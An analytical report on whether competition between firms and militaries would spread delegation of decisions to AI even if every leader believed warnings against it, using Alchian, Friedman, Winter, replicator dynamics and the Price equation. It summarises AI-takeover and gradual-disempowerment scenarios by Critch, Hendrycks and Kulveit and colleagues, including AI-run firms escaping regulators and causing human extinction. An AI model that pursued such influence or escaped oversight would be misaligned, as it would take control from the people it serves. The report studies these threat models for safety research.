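# Whether market and military competition would spread delegation to AI regardless of what leaders believe

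## The claim and where it comes from

Evolutionary economics explains which firms and business practices become common mainly by their results, and only secondarily by what managers intend. Profitable firms can expand and firms that keep losing money close, so the mix of firms changes over the years, sometimes in a direction that no manager planned. Several researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have borrowed this reasoning. They argue that companies, governments and armed forces that let AI systems make their decisions would outgrow those that keep people in charge, and that human control over large institutions could shrink as a result without anyone choosing it.

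Pessimists argue that the organizations that delegate the most to AI would take over even if every leader understood the danger. Suppose that scientists, or the AI systems themselves, correctly warn every leader of a company or an army that handing over decisions will gradually cost people their control over what these organizations do, and that every leader believes the warning. Pessimists expect that some leaders would hold back and others would delegate anyway, and that after a while most of the economy would belong to those who delegated.

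The pessimist's reply doesn't depend on anyone being foolish. A chief executive may accept that widespread delegation endangers everyone and still sign a contract to delegate her own firm's work to AI, because her firm alone adds little to the danger and the contract cuts her costs substantially. In this report, an honest warning means accurate advice, from people or AI systems, about the dangers of delegation. Heeding it means delegating less as a result, not just believing it.

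### Travellers, gasoline and wages

The modern form of the reasoning goes back to *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) by Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California at Los Angeles. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) traces Alchian's argument to two experiences. The first was a quarrel among economists in the 1940s. Richard Lester argued that the textbook theory of the firm must be wrong because businessmen do not think in terms of its cost calculations, and Fritz Machlup defended the theory by answering that they do. Alchian thought both positions irrelevant. The second experience was his work on the cost of building aircraft for the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded largely by the US Air Force. Contractors used formulas to predict how much labour each further plane would need, and Alchian found that for a run of 1,000 planes the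 predictions missed by 25 percent on average. If people with good production records could be that far off, a manager could hardly carry out an instruction to maximize profits.

The article puts this in terms of probability. Any action open to a firm has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads of different actions overlap, so nobody can tell beforehand which action will earn the most. Firms that turn out to make money survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning, if any, lay behind their choices.

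To show how much follows from this alone, Alchian first assumes that nobody has any foresight. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be after a while, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. An observer might call the travellers still moving wise or efficient, though they were only lucky. If the gasoline is then moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers can drive again and the traffic forms a new pattern, although no traveller has changed his route.

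The second half of the example matters more for AI. Whoever places the gasoline decides where the traffic goes without having to persuade any drivers. In business and war, the gasoline corresponds to the selection environment, meaning the laws, customers, lenders, rivals and enemies that determine which organizations grow. Warning drivers about a road's dangers may affect traffic less than moving the gasoline would.

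His case about wages is closer to automation. Wages rise, and an economist asks every businessman in an industry whether he has adjusted his labour force. They all truthfully say no. But the firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving. As the high-cost firms close, the average amount of labour per unit of capital falls across those that remain, so the businessmen's answers don't show that wages have no effect on employment. The same reasoning applies to delegation. If every executive in an industry sincerely denied any plan to hand more decisions to AI, that would not settle whether AI will be making more of the industry's decisions in ten years.

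The article makes two further points that bear on leaders who take a warning seriously. First, survival depends on doing better than actual competitors, so the relatively fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If delegating slightly more than rivals gives an advantage, general caution does not remove it. Second, the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than to careful people who gather facts. This is a problem for anyone who relies on warnings, because careful people are the most likely to act on them.

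Alchian's emphasis on luck is also a reason to be cautious about treating a company's success as proof that its methods work. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Suppose two million Parisians are paired off, and each pair tosses a coin once a second, eight hours a day, until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck alone, and we can't tell without knowing how many businesses started. Similarly, a few very successful companies run by AI would show little about the merits of delegation until someone had counted the companies that tried the same thing and failed.

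Near its end, the article also states a limit to this mechanism. How common a practice becomes depends on the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it does well once tried. Competition selects from "the various actions actually tried", not from a list of ideal ones. If every leader heeded the warning, nobody would delegate, and competition would have nothing to select. But a few exceptions would be enough. The article adds that even when people judge on the best available evidence, their judgments differ, and the spread of what they do can look as if each had chosen at random. A thousand executives who all believe the same warning will still include some who think their own case is safe.

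The limit applies to safe arrangements too. There may be a way of keeping people in charge that neither slows a firm down nor raises its prices, but competition cannot spread it if no one has tried it. The article warns in its closing pages that an economist may be "pushing his luck too far" in expecting convergence on the best action. Levallois reads the article as less guarded, trusting that industries will end up consisting of profit-maximizing firms.

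Edith Penrose objected to the comparison with biology soon after Alchian's article appeared, and he answered that his theory did not depend on it. Critics have continued to ask what a firm passes on in the way that an organism passes on genes.

### How much an organization can hand over

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make decisions that a person used to make, with little or no human review. The amount of review varies widely. For example, a wholesaler could use AI to order stock from its suppliers with any of four levels of review.

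1. The AI advises. It forecasts sales, and a buyer decides what to order.
2. A person approves each decision. The system drafts every order, and none goes out until the buyer has signed it.
3. A person can veto. The orders go out at six every evening unless the buyer stops one.
4. Nobody reviews. The system orders, pays and changes suppliers, and the buyer, if the firm still employs one, sees the monthly totals.

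The large step is from approval to veto, because it reverses what happens when the buyer does nothing. If the buyer is ill or distracted, ordering stops under approval but continues under a veto. Delegation in the strict sense therefore begins with the veto, though a buyer who has to sign four thousand orders a day is approving them in name only. The same range of arrangements exists in air defence. A computer can mark an incoming missile on the screen, wait for an officer's order to fire, fire unless the officer intervenes, or fire by itself. An officer with a veto may have only a few seconds to use it, and if that is too little time to intervene, there is effectively no review.

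Most organizations will delegate different decisions to different degrees. A bank might let a model set card limits without review but only advise on large corporate loans. A delegating organization is one that delegates more of its decisions than its rivals do, so the term is relative. If every bank handed over the same decisions to the same degree, none of them would be a delegating organization, and competition could not favour one over another for delegating more.

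A firm may gradually stop reviewing an AI system's work without ever deciding to. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how this could happen in a story it labels fictional and speculative. At first people check the system's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save time. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions then finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. Open-ended tasks call for wider powers, so in time the system gets access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and authority to hire and dismiss staff. The story is relevant to honest warnings because every step follows a run of good results, so even a leader who believes the general warning has the firm's own good experience to weigh against it each time.

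### Selection, imitation and race

Delegation could spread through a population of organizations by three routes.

Selection is change that happens because some organizations grow or survive more than others, even if none changes its conduct. Suppose ten freight brokers serve a port. Two let software quote prices and accept loads through the night, and eight keep people on the telephone. Ten years later, the two handle most of the freight and three of the eight have closed. Software now decides where most of the cargo goes, although no broker decided to delegate more than it did at the start. The Chicago roads example works the same way, and Alchian says explicitly that his prediction does not require any single firm to change.

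Imitation is change that happens when organizations copy others that appear successful. An insurer sees that a competitor has grown quickly since it let a model settle small claims, and does the same, though the growth may have come from cheaper policies. Alchian argued that managers who cannot calculate the best action still have good reason to copy, partly because it spares them a decision of their own that would look inexcusable if it failed. He saw customary mark-ups and standard accounting ratios as imitation of this kind that had become fixed rules. A firm that copies badly also sometimes finds something better than the original, which others then copy.

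In a race, delegation spreads because leaders expect their rivals to delegate. For example, a navy might let its ships' defences fire without an officer's approval because its admirals expect a neighbouring navy to do so within the year. The neighbour has not yet done so, but its admirals are reading similar forecasts about the first navy, and both sides would prefer that neither did it.

These routes depend on belief to different degrees. The naval race depends on what each side expects the other to do, so a promise that both could verify might end it. An honest warning might also help if each side knew that the other had taken it seriously. The insurer copies a competitor because of a belief about why that competitor succeeded, so better evidence or a decision to heed the warning could stop the copying. Selection among the freight brokers doesn't depend on belief at all, so a warning can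 affect selection only if some broker heeds it and puts people back on the phone.

Strictly speaking, a claim about what would happen "regardless of what leaders believe" is therefore a claim about selection. Executives might also automate in a panic about their competitors, which would be serious, but a change of mind could halt it. In practice, selection, imitation and racing reinforce one another. Other firms copy the broker that grows, and rumours of its success start a race. Alchian himself compared imitation in economic life to heredity in biology, because it carries successful practices from one firm to another.

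### Three versions about AI

Andrew Critch, a researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in March 2021. "Multipolar" refers to a world with many powerful users of AI, none of them dominant. The post tells a story about what Critch calls the production web, which begins with software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff. Companies that do not automate heavily begin to fall behind, which pressures the others to adopt the software. The most automated companies close deals fastest and trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they can operate without input from anyone else. Within a few years most of them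 have replaced all their human workers, on very generous retirement terms. Their products are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that the companies do harm, and regulators can no longer follow what they are doing. By the time people are collectively certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short.

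The post then retells the story with other people taking the steps, and the ending stays the same. In one retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves to avoid losing the companies' business to digital currencies, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or become less important. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out which steps, just as a group of friends walking to a restaurant will get there no matter who is in front, even if one of them briefly wanders off. Competitive pressure acts as a control loop that keeps removing slower ways of producing things.

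In Critch's story, selection acts on firms and their methods of production and, in the version with the banks, on countries. Falling behind is selection, while the rush to adopt the software is imitation or a race, and the story does not separate them. The story also leaves out the case in which everyone is honestly warned from the start, since board members worry while the change is under way but the general public understands too late. Saying that the outcome does not depend on who acts is also different from saying that it does not depend on what they believe. The story assumes that governments and banks fall behind sooner or later, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Critch calls the problem tractable and does not present the outcome as inevitable. He recommends both giving the agents strong preferences against human marginalization and reducing the competitive pressure itself.

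In Hendrycks's version, selection acts on the AI systems themselves. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems would meet all three, because users adapt them to different purposes, developers build new systems out of old ones, and customers abandon weaker products. These conditions don't require biology. The Price equation, a standard mathematical description of how a trait changes in frequency, makes no reference to genes and requires only some similarity between one version and the next.

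In this account, AI designs compete with one another, and firms are mostly the environment in which they do so. Companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones, so the better designs spread mainly through imitation. The account also includes selection among organizations, since it holds that companies and countries which resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted". The one large exception is that unprecedented economic and global coordination could prevent the struggle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) later added the military side of the argument, which is that states with no authority above them put their own strength first and that AI adoption will help determine how strong they are.

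One of Hendrycks's examples shows why it matters whether selection acts on designs or on organizations. Google's browser Chrome drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer. In 2022 Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer and turned to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Microsoft survived even though its design died out. So evidence that AI designs evolve does not yet show that organizations that delegate to AI displace those that don't. Delegation could spread to every firm in an industry through copying, without any of them going bankrupt. Honest warnings would then have a better chance of working, since each firm's leaders could decide not to copy.

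*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state. The title refers to people losing influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any AI suddenly seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without human participation. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US national output, and around 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour, so people steer the economy as customers and workers without having to try. Similarly, beliefs and customs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. In the terms used here, the selection environment has consisted largely of people. If AI systems take over the work, and then much of the production and spread of ideas, this check on institutions and culture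 weakens.

In this account, selection acts on firms and states, but the distinctive addition is that it also acts on practices, including ideas, beliefs and values, which spread or die out depending on how well they replicate. How delegation would spread is less clear. In their summary, Kulveit and colleagues describe pure selection, in which those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They expect that companies with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might cease to be competitive at all. However, much of the detail is about leaders responding to incentives, such as lower costs, faster administration and the fear of falling behind another country, which is as often imitation or a race as it is selection.

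They do take up the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They answer that firms which profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. If so, the organizations that competition favours would go on to reshape the laws and customers that favoured them. The Chicago example leaves out this possibility because somebody else decides where its gasoline stations are. They also cite Allan Dafoe's 2015 argument that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a time to make uncompetitive choices. That argument bears more directly on the question of honest warnings.

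All three works argue from scenarios and the general logic of competition. They give reasons to expect that organizations that delegate to AI would grow faster, but they don't estimate how much faster. Without that estimate, it is unclear whether leaders who heed a warning about delegation could keep up.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out in quite the following form, but it can carry the common core of what they claim.

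1. Organizations differ in how much they delegate. Even after every leader has heard the honest warning and believed it, some let AI make more of their decisions than others do.
2. Delegation brings growth or survival. Delegating organizations expand faster than the rest, or fail less often. Their yearly growth rate minus that of the others is the growth advantage, written *s*.
3. The difference persists. An organization that delegates heavily this year still does so years later, and its practices carry over to its successors and to the firms that copy it.
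4. The advantage outweighs heeding. Leaders who act on the warning return some share of delegated activity to human decision each year. That share is the heeding rate, written *h*, and the premise is that *s* is larger than *h*.
5. The selection environment stays as it is. Laws, customers, lenders, rivals and enemies go on determining who grows in the way they do now.

If all five hold, delegating organizations come to account for most economic and military activity, whatever their leaders think of it.

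The argument grants belief at the outset, and none of its other premises mention it. A warning can change the result only by changing what people do. It could reduce the number of organizations that delegate more than their rivals, raise the heeding rate, or lead voters and governments to change the selection environment. The conclusion is also narrower than the stories it comes from. It concerns shares of activity, and would be true even if AI systems made most decisions and made them well. The extinction at the end of Critch's story and Hendrycks's thesis that the most influential AI systems will be selfish both need further premises about what AI systems do once decisions are delegated to them.

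## How fast selection works, and when heeding can offset it

The fourth premise compares two rates, so the dispute over honest warnings is partly about arithmetic. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, responded to the claim that limited resources and competition always produce selection pressure by asking how much they produce. Corporations compete and sometimes fail, but he doubted that they copy themselves faithfully enough, or often enough, to evolve complex features as organisms do. A reader replied that selection can have large effects without producing anything complex, because a type that is very rare at first can come to dominate by growing faster than the others. The argument about delegation requires only this simpler kind of selection.

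### Selection when nobody heeds

Suppose some firms in an industry delegate, the rest don't, and no firm ever switches. Let *D* be the yearly sales of the delegating firms and *R* the sales of the rest. The delegating firms' share of activity is *p* = *D*/(*D* + *R*). *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) starts from the same setup, with two types of trader whose capital grows at different rates, and derives how the share changes.

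1. *D* grows at a yearly rate *a* and *R* at a rate *b*. The growth advantage *s* is *a* − *b*.
2. The industry as a whole grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by share: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.
3. The share *p* grows at the delegating firms' rate minus the industry's rate, which simplifies to *s*(1 − *p*). Multiplying by *p* gives the yearly change in the share:

*dp/dt = s p(1 − p)*

This is the replicator equation for two types. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) gives the general form for any number of types, in which each type's share grows at its own rate minus the average rate.

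Only the difference between the two groups' growth rates affects how fast delegation spreads. If delegating firms grow by 7 percent a year and the others by 2 percent, delegation spreads as fast as it would if the delegating firms stayed the same size and the others shrank by 5 percent a year. In the first case, a firm that keeps people in charge could expand every year, never come close to bankruptcy, and still end up with a negligible share of the market.

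The product *p*(1 − *p*) makes the change slow at first. With *s* at 0.20, a share of 1 percent rises by only 0.2 percentage points in a year, while a share of 50 percent rises by about 5 points. The ratio of *D* to *R* grows at the constant rate *s*. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent raises that ratio 99-fold, from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/*s* years, or about 4.6/*s*.

| Growth advantage (*s*) | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
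|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 23 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

These values of *s*, like all the rates and shares in the examples that follow, are illustrations, not estimates. How strongly competition selects firms and how much AI adds to a firm's growth would have to be measured. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.20 means growth of about 22 percent over a year.

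A warning could work before the process starts, by persuading firms not to delegate in the first place. If it dissuaded nine in ten of the early delegators, the starting share would be 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. At an advantage of 0.20, this would delay the spread of delegation by only about 12 years. At 0.05, the delay would be about 46 years, which is long enough for much else to change.

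The equation leaves out luck, which matters when very few firms delegate. According to Yudkowsky, a new mutation with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population. Most such mutations disappear by accident while they are rare. The first firm to hand its purchasing to an AI system might likewise fail because of a lawsuit or a bad lease. The equation is a better guide once dozens of firms delegate and their accidents roughly cancel out.

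The growth advantage may also change as delegation spreads. In the model with two types of trader, one type's advantage falls steadily as that type becomes more common, and both can survive if the advantage reaches zero before the other type has vanished. Delegation could work the same way if some customers wanted a person to answer for decisions and paid more for this as the firms offering it became scarce. For example, if the advantage starts at 0.20 and falls by 0.025 for every ten percentage points of share that delegating firms gain, it reaches zero at 80 percent, and delegation stops spreading there even though no leader has heeded anything.

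Critch's production web has the opposite pattern, since his automated companies do business most quickly with one another. Delegating in such a market could put a firm at a disadvantage while few others do it and give it an advantage once many do. If that change came when 20 percent of firms delegated, delegation would shrink below that share and take over above it. A warning that kept the share at 15 percent would succeed permanently, while one that arrived at 25 percent would have to overcome a growing advantage.

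### Adding leaders who heed

Now suppose that leaders return a share *h* of delegated activity to human decision each year. The equation gains a second term:

*dp/dt = s p(1 − p) − h p*

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at *p* = 1 − *h*/*s*. With an advantage of 0.20 and a heeding rate of 0.05, delegation settles at 75 percent, and getting from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about 33 years, compared with 23 without heeding. A heeding rate of 0.10 lowers the final share to 50 percent, and a rate of 0.15 lowers it to 25 percent. If *h* is at least as large as *s*, delegation dies out however common it was at the start.

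Whether delegation would spread "regardless of what leaders believe" therefore depends on the sizes of *s* and *h*. The claim is true where the advantage is large and leaders return little delegated activity, and false where they return it faster than competition adds more. If every executive in an industry believed the warning but delegated as much as before, the heeding rate *h* would be zero, and the industry's delegated share would follow the first equation as if nobody had heard the warning. The pessimists could therefore be right about what universal belief would achieve but wrong about universal heeding.

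Because *h* is a yearly rate, a single large reversal has less effect than it appears to. Suppose delegation has reached half of an industry, and leaders alarmed by a report return nine-tenths of it at once. The share drops to 5 percent. If they then resume business as usual and the advantage is 0.20, the share is back at 50 percent in about 15 years. At the same advantage, returning just a fifth of delegated activity every year would make delegation die out.

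The equation also treats all delegated activity as equally likely to return to people. In practice some leaders would heed more than others, which supports the pessimists' case. Suppose the leaders of half the delegated activity return 20 percent of it to people each year, and the leaders of the other half return none. The average heeding rate starts at 10 percent. After ten years it has fallen to about 2.4 percent, because most of the activity still delegated belongs to leaders who never heed. Early caution may therefore be a poor predictor of the heeding rate a decade later. The long-run result depends on the least cautious leaders, unless they are replaced or a rule binds them too.

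New delegators also keep appearing. Some are start-ups, some are new managers whom the warning leaves unmoved, and some are firms that drop their checks little by little, as in Hendrycks's story. If a share *m* of all other activity becomes delegated each year for such reasons, the equation is:

*dp/dt = s p(1 − p) − h p + m(1 − p)*

Suppose delegation has an advantage (*s*) of 0.05, the heeding rate (*h*) is 0.20, and the inflow (*m*) is 0.001, meaning that one part in a thousand of the remaining activity shifts to AI each year. Delegation's share then stays near 0.7 percent, or roughly *m*/(*h* − *s*), because new cases keep arising but leaders reverse them before they can grow much.

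With the same trickle but the first two rates swapped, so that the advantage *s* is 0.20 and heeding *h* is 0.05, the share delegating rises from zero to 50 percent in about 36 years and settles slightly above 75 percent. The few exceptions that Alchian's argument needs are therefore enough only if *s* is larger than *h*.

The inflow also makes the threshold between the two cases less sharp. With *s* and *h* both at 0.05, heeding would eventually eliminate delegation if there were no inflow, but an inflow of 0.001 keeps it at about 13 percent. A society that wanted to keep delegation rare would need a heeding rate well above the growth advantage, especially if it could not measure either one precisely.

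### Selection between organizations and change within them

So far, organizations have either delegated or not. Most real ones delegate some decisions and keep others, and the degree changes over time. The Price equation covers this case. George Price, a chemist who had also worked on computers at IBM, developed it after turning to evolutionary theory. Andersen (2004), in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, applies it to firms:

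*w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)*

Here *z* is the share of its decisions that an organization delegates, and *w* is one plus the organization's growth rate. A bar means an average weighted by size, and Δ means the change over the period. The left-hand side is the change in average delegation multiplied by the average of *w*.

The first term on the right, the covariance between growth and delegation, measures selection between organizations. It is positive if organizations that delegate more also grow more. The second term is the average change within organizations, with more weight given to those that grow. Andersen calls it the innovation effect, but it also covers imitation, learning, and the loss of knowledge that a firm fails to retain. Heeding belongs in this term too, because a leader who heeds changes what her own organization does.

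In a hypothetical industry, two groups of firms start the year at equal size. One group delegates 80 percent of its decisions to AI and grows by 10 percent that year. The other delegates 20 percent and grows by 2 percent. Average delegation at the start is 50 percent, and the industry grows by 6 percent.

If no firm changes its conduct, the first group has 51.9 percent of the activity after a year and the second has 48.1 percent. Selection alone has then raised average delegation by 1.13 percentage points, to 51.13 percent. In the equation, each group's growth differs from the average by 0.04 and its delegation by 0.30, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012. Dividing this by the average growth of 1.06 gives 0.0113, the same 1.13 percentage points.

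If every leader heeds the warning and each group cuts its delegation by 2 percentage points during the year, the industry average falls by 0.87 points, because selection adds 1.13. If each group cuts by only 1 point, the average still rises by 0.13 points, even though every leader has believed the warning and acted on it, and every firm delegates less than it did a year ago. The cuts would also have to continue, because selection adds about another 1.1 points the following year as long as the two groups remain 60 points apart and grow at these rates.

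How much selection adds depends heavily on how much organizations differ. Its effect is proportional to the variance in delegation, which falls with the square of the gap between the two groups. In the example, each ten points of delegation goes with about 1.3 points of extra growth. If that relationship stayed the same but the two groups delegated 52 and 48 percent, selection would add about 0.005 percentage points a year, less than a two-hundredth of what it added before. The first premise, that organizations differ in how much they delegate, therefore affects how fast selection works as well as whether it starts. A common standard that kept all firms close together would slow selection almost to nothing, even if it permitted substantial delegation. The replicator equation reflects this because *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a characteristic that an organization either has or lacks.

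The Price equation also separates two processes that the replicator equation can combine. In the model of the two types of trader, successful behaviour spreads through imitation as well as through flows of capital. A rising curve of delegation might therefore fit the replicator equation perfectly without any selection in the sense used here. An economist with records of each firm's growth and delegation could tell the two processes apart. An insurer that takes a rival's customers because it has already automated its claims department adds to the Price equation's first term, and a rival that then copies the automated department adds to the second.

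Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes delegation spreading entirely by the second route. In her model, people who use AI systems learn from experience whether to check the output or rely on it. Relying on it can suit each person while lowering the standards of evidence that everyone shares, which she treats as a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen even if no user outgrows another. Hila argues that better communication and institutional norms can improve the outcome by committing users to check. Such norms change conduct directly, so her argument gives more reason for hope about countering imitation and habit than about countering selection.

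Change within an organization can come from selection among its parts as well as from its leader's decisions. Andersen points out that one can apply the Price equation again inside each firm, treating its plants or departments as the competing units. Suppose a bank lends through branches, where staff decide, and through a website, where a model decides. If the website's business grows faster, the bank delegates more each year even if no one changes a rule. To reduce the bank's overall delegation, its leader would have to return more decisions to staff than this drift shifts to the model. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the equation to firms that contain both people and AI systems, with separate terms for selection among the people, selection among the AI systems, and the effects of each on the other. Leaders who try to heed may therefore have to offset selection inside their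 firms as well as competition from outside.

### What the growth figures can hide

Even if firms that delegate heavily grow faster, delegation may not be the cause, because those firms may also be younger, better financed or better managed. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, simulated 100 firms with three characteristics, one that slowed growth and two that sped it up. When the characteristics were unrelated, the harmful one became less common. When it had a correlation of 0.95 with one of the helpful ones, it could become slightly more common even though it still slowed growth. The simulation does not measure how often this happens in real industries.

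Forecasting whether delegating firms will take over under present conditions requires knowing their whole growth advantage, whatever its source, but a leader deciding whether to heed needs to know only how much of that advantage she would lose by returning decisions to people. If her firm owes its growth mainly to cheap capital, she could give up much of its delegation and lose little growth, and a high heeding rate would be easier to sustain than one would expect from the raw growth figures.

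The Price equation cannot settle such questions, because it is true by definition. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is correct but uninformative. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs that answer. He defends the equation as a definition of selection but agrees that it does not predict what a population will do. It has a similarly limited use in the argument about AI, where it helps researchers avoid counting every increase in delegation as evidence of selection and identify what they would have to measure instead.

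Prediction also requires assuming that the growth advantage lasts. Andersen recommends the Price equation for fairly short periods, because the pressures on firms change as their industry fills up and the industries around it evolve. Growth rates from a few ordinary years would also miss the effects of rare disasters. The projection of 9 years at an advantage of 0.50 depends on the selection environment staying the same for about a decade, while the projection of 92 years at 0.05 depends on it staying the same for most of a century, through many changes of government, law and technology.

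## Whether competition selects firms strongly, and what firms pass on

If firms that delegate to AI had a lasting growth advantage, delegation would spread through their industry. But competition might give better-run firms only a slight advantage, or firms might change their practices too often for any advantage to last. Economists have argued about both possibilities since the 1950s, mostly to learn whether they could safely assume that firms maximize profits.

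Milton Friedman used selection to defend that assumption in a 1953 essay on method in economics. He accepted that businessmen do not work through the equations in economics textbooks, any more than expert billiard players calculate their shots mathematically. But he argued that a firm whose conduct happens to come close to maximizing its returns will prosper and gain the means to expand, while other firms will lose resources and last only if outsiders keep supplying more. He concluded that economists may describe firms as if they maximized profits, whatever their managers are thinking. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), a survey of evolutionary research on firms, notes that Alchian had claimed only that competition would favour firms that did better than their rivals, whereas Friedman expected the survivors to do about as well as possible.

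If Friedman was right and delegating to AI were the most profitable way to run a firm, researchers would not need to study how executives choose between AI and people, because the surviving firms would all delegate. The reasoning leaves open how long this would take.

Some legal scholars still rely on a strong form of this argument. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, treat a firm's survival as some evidence that its practices are efficient, even those that look wasteful, such as redundant steps in decision-making, which may limit the damage from employees' biases. By this reasoning, a bank that requires two officers to approve every large loan may have survived partly because of the second signature, and an executive who replaced both officers with a model could remove a safeguard whose value nobody had noticed. But the bank survived while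 people made the lending decisions, so its survival is weak evidence of whether a second signature would still be worth requiring once a model, with different weaknesses, made the first assessment.

### The objections of Penrose and Winter

Penrose published her criticism in 1952, a year before Friedman's essay. She aimed it at Alchian and at Kenneth Boulding, an economist who compared social institutions to an ecology. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she accepted that comparisons can enliven a dull analysis, but held that a comparison explains something only if the two processes have enough in common. Unlike organisms, firms plan their growth, and in her own theory they grow because businessmen look for profits.

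She also found a gap in Alchian's reasoning. According to Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization*, she argued that competition cannot be relied on to eliminate badly adapted firms unless the people running them want something, such as profit, that brings them into conflict. Tokumaru adds that selection depends on continuity because it takes time. If firms acted at random from one year to the next, a firm that did well this year would have no particular tendency to do well again, and competition would have nothing stable to select.

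Penrose also objected that firms respond to uncertainty by trying to change their surroundings. To predict which firms will survive, an economist would have to know how everyone will react to a change and to each other's reactions. She thought economists knew far too little to do this. Forecasts about AI face the same difficulty. An insurer that delegates to AI might use its profits to lobby for looser rules, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, or its success might alarm a legislature into tightening them.

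Levallois points out a moral argument in Penrose's article that later readers have mostly ignored. Penrose complained that talk of natural laws diverts attention from human decisions and public policy, and makes the growth of firms seem inevitable. In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to breeding a prize rose by sacrificing the buds around it, and had called this a law of nature and of God. But a gardener chooses which buds to cut. The claim that AI would spread "regardless of what leaders believe" can give the same impression, even though people also decide on the laws and loans that determine which firms grow. Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics late in life.

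Sidney Winter replied directly to Friedman in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), which separated what a firm does from the rule that leads it to do it. Tokumaru describes Winter's model as follows.

1. Each firm has a rule for setting its output and price. Some firms follow a rule that maximizes profit, and others follow habits, such as adding a customary margin to their costs.
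2. Firms that make a profit reinvest it and grow. Firms that make losses shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size.
3. Eventually the industry may reach a state in which every remaining firm breaks even. Growth and decline then stop, and so does selection.

Several rules can lead to the same action in that final state. A firm that calculates the best price and a firm that arrives at it by habit will both survive, because competition acts on what firms do. Competition would favor one over the other only after a large and lasting change in conditions, and Winter doubted that such a change could be counted on.

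His distinction implies that a firm with human review can grow more slowly than its rivals even when the review is sensible. Suppose two wholesalers use the same AI system to order stock, and one also employs a buyer who can veto its orders. In ordinary years the buyer approves everything, so the two firms place identical orders. The buyer's salary lowers profits every month, while the veto raises them only in the rare month when it stops a disastrous order. If no such month comes for ten years, the firm with the buyer will grow more slowly throughout that time.

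Winter also identified ways less profitable conduct can persist. A poor rule can stay common if many new firms keep entering the market with it. And when successful firms expand, they change the conditions that made them successful, for example by bidding up the price of what they buy. If firms that delegate to AI all needed more computing power, its price could rise and remove part of their advantage. Tokumaru describes a later simulation by Ulrich Witt in which firms that maximized profits earned the most but were less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers operated at almost exactly the right scale for expected demand, which left them little margin when demand changed. A company that dismissed everyone its AI made redundant might be fragile in the same way.

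Winter's *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) summarized his early work, which found that whether selection favours profit maximizers depends on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson observed in *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) that economists still often quoted Friedman's essay, but that Winter's reply was less well known.

### Routines and inertia

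For selection to work, something about a firm has to stay the same while the firm grows or shrinks. Winter and Richard Nelson called this a routine and compared routines to genes in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In their 2002 review, *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, they hold that skills and routines govern what firms do, and that learning and selection shape those skills and routines.

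Routines include a firm's procedures, conventions, technologies and rules of thumb. Tokumaru stresses that they differ from visible behaviour. An observer who sees a firm cut its prices every January cannot tell whether its routine is to respond to the season or to a competitor's January sale. The difference would show only in a year when the competitor held no sale.

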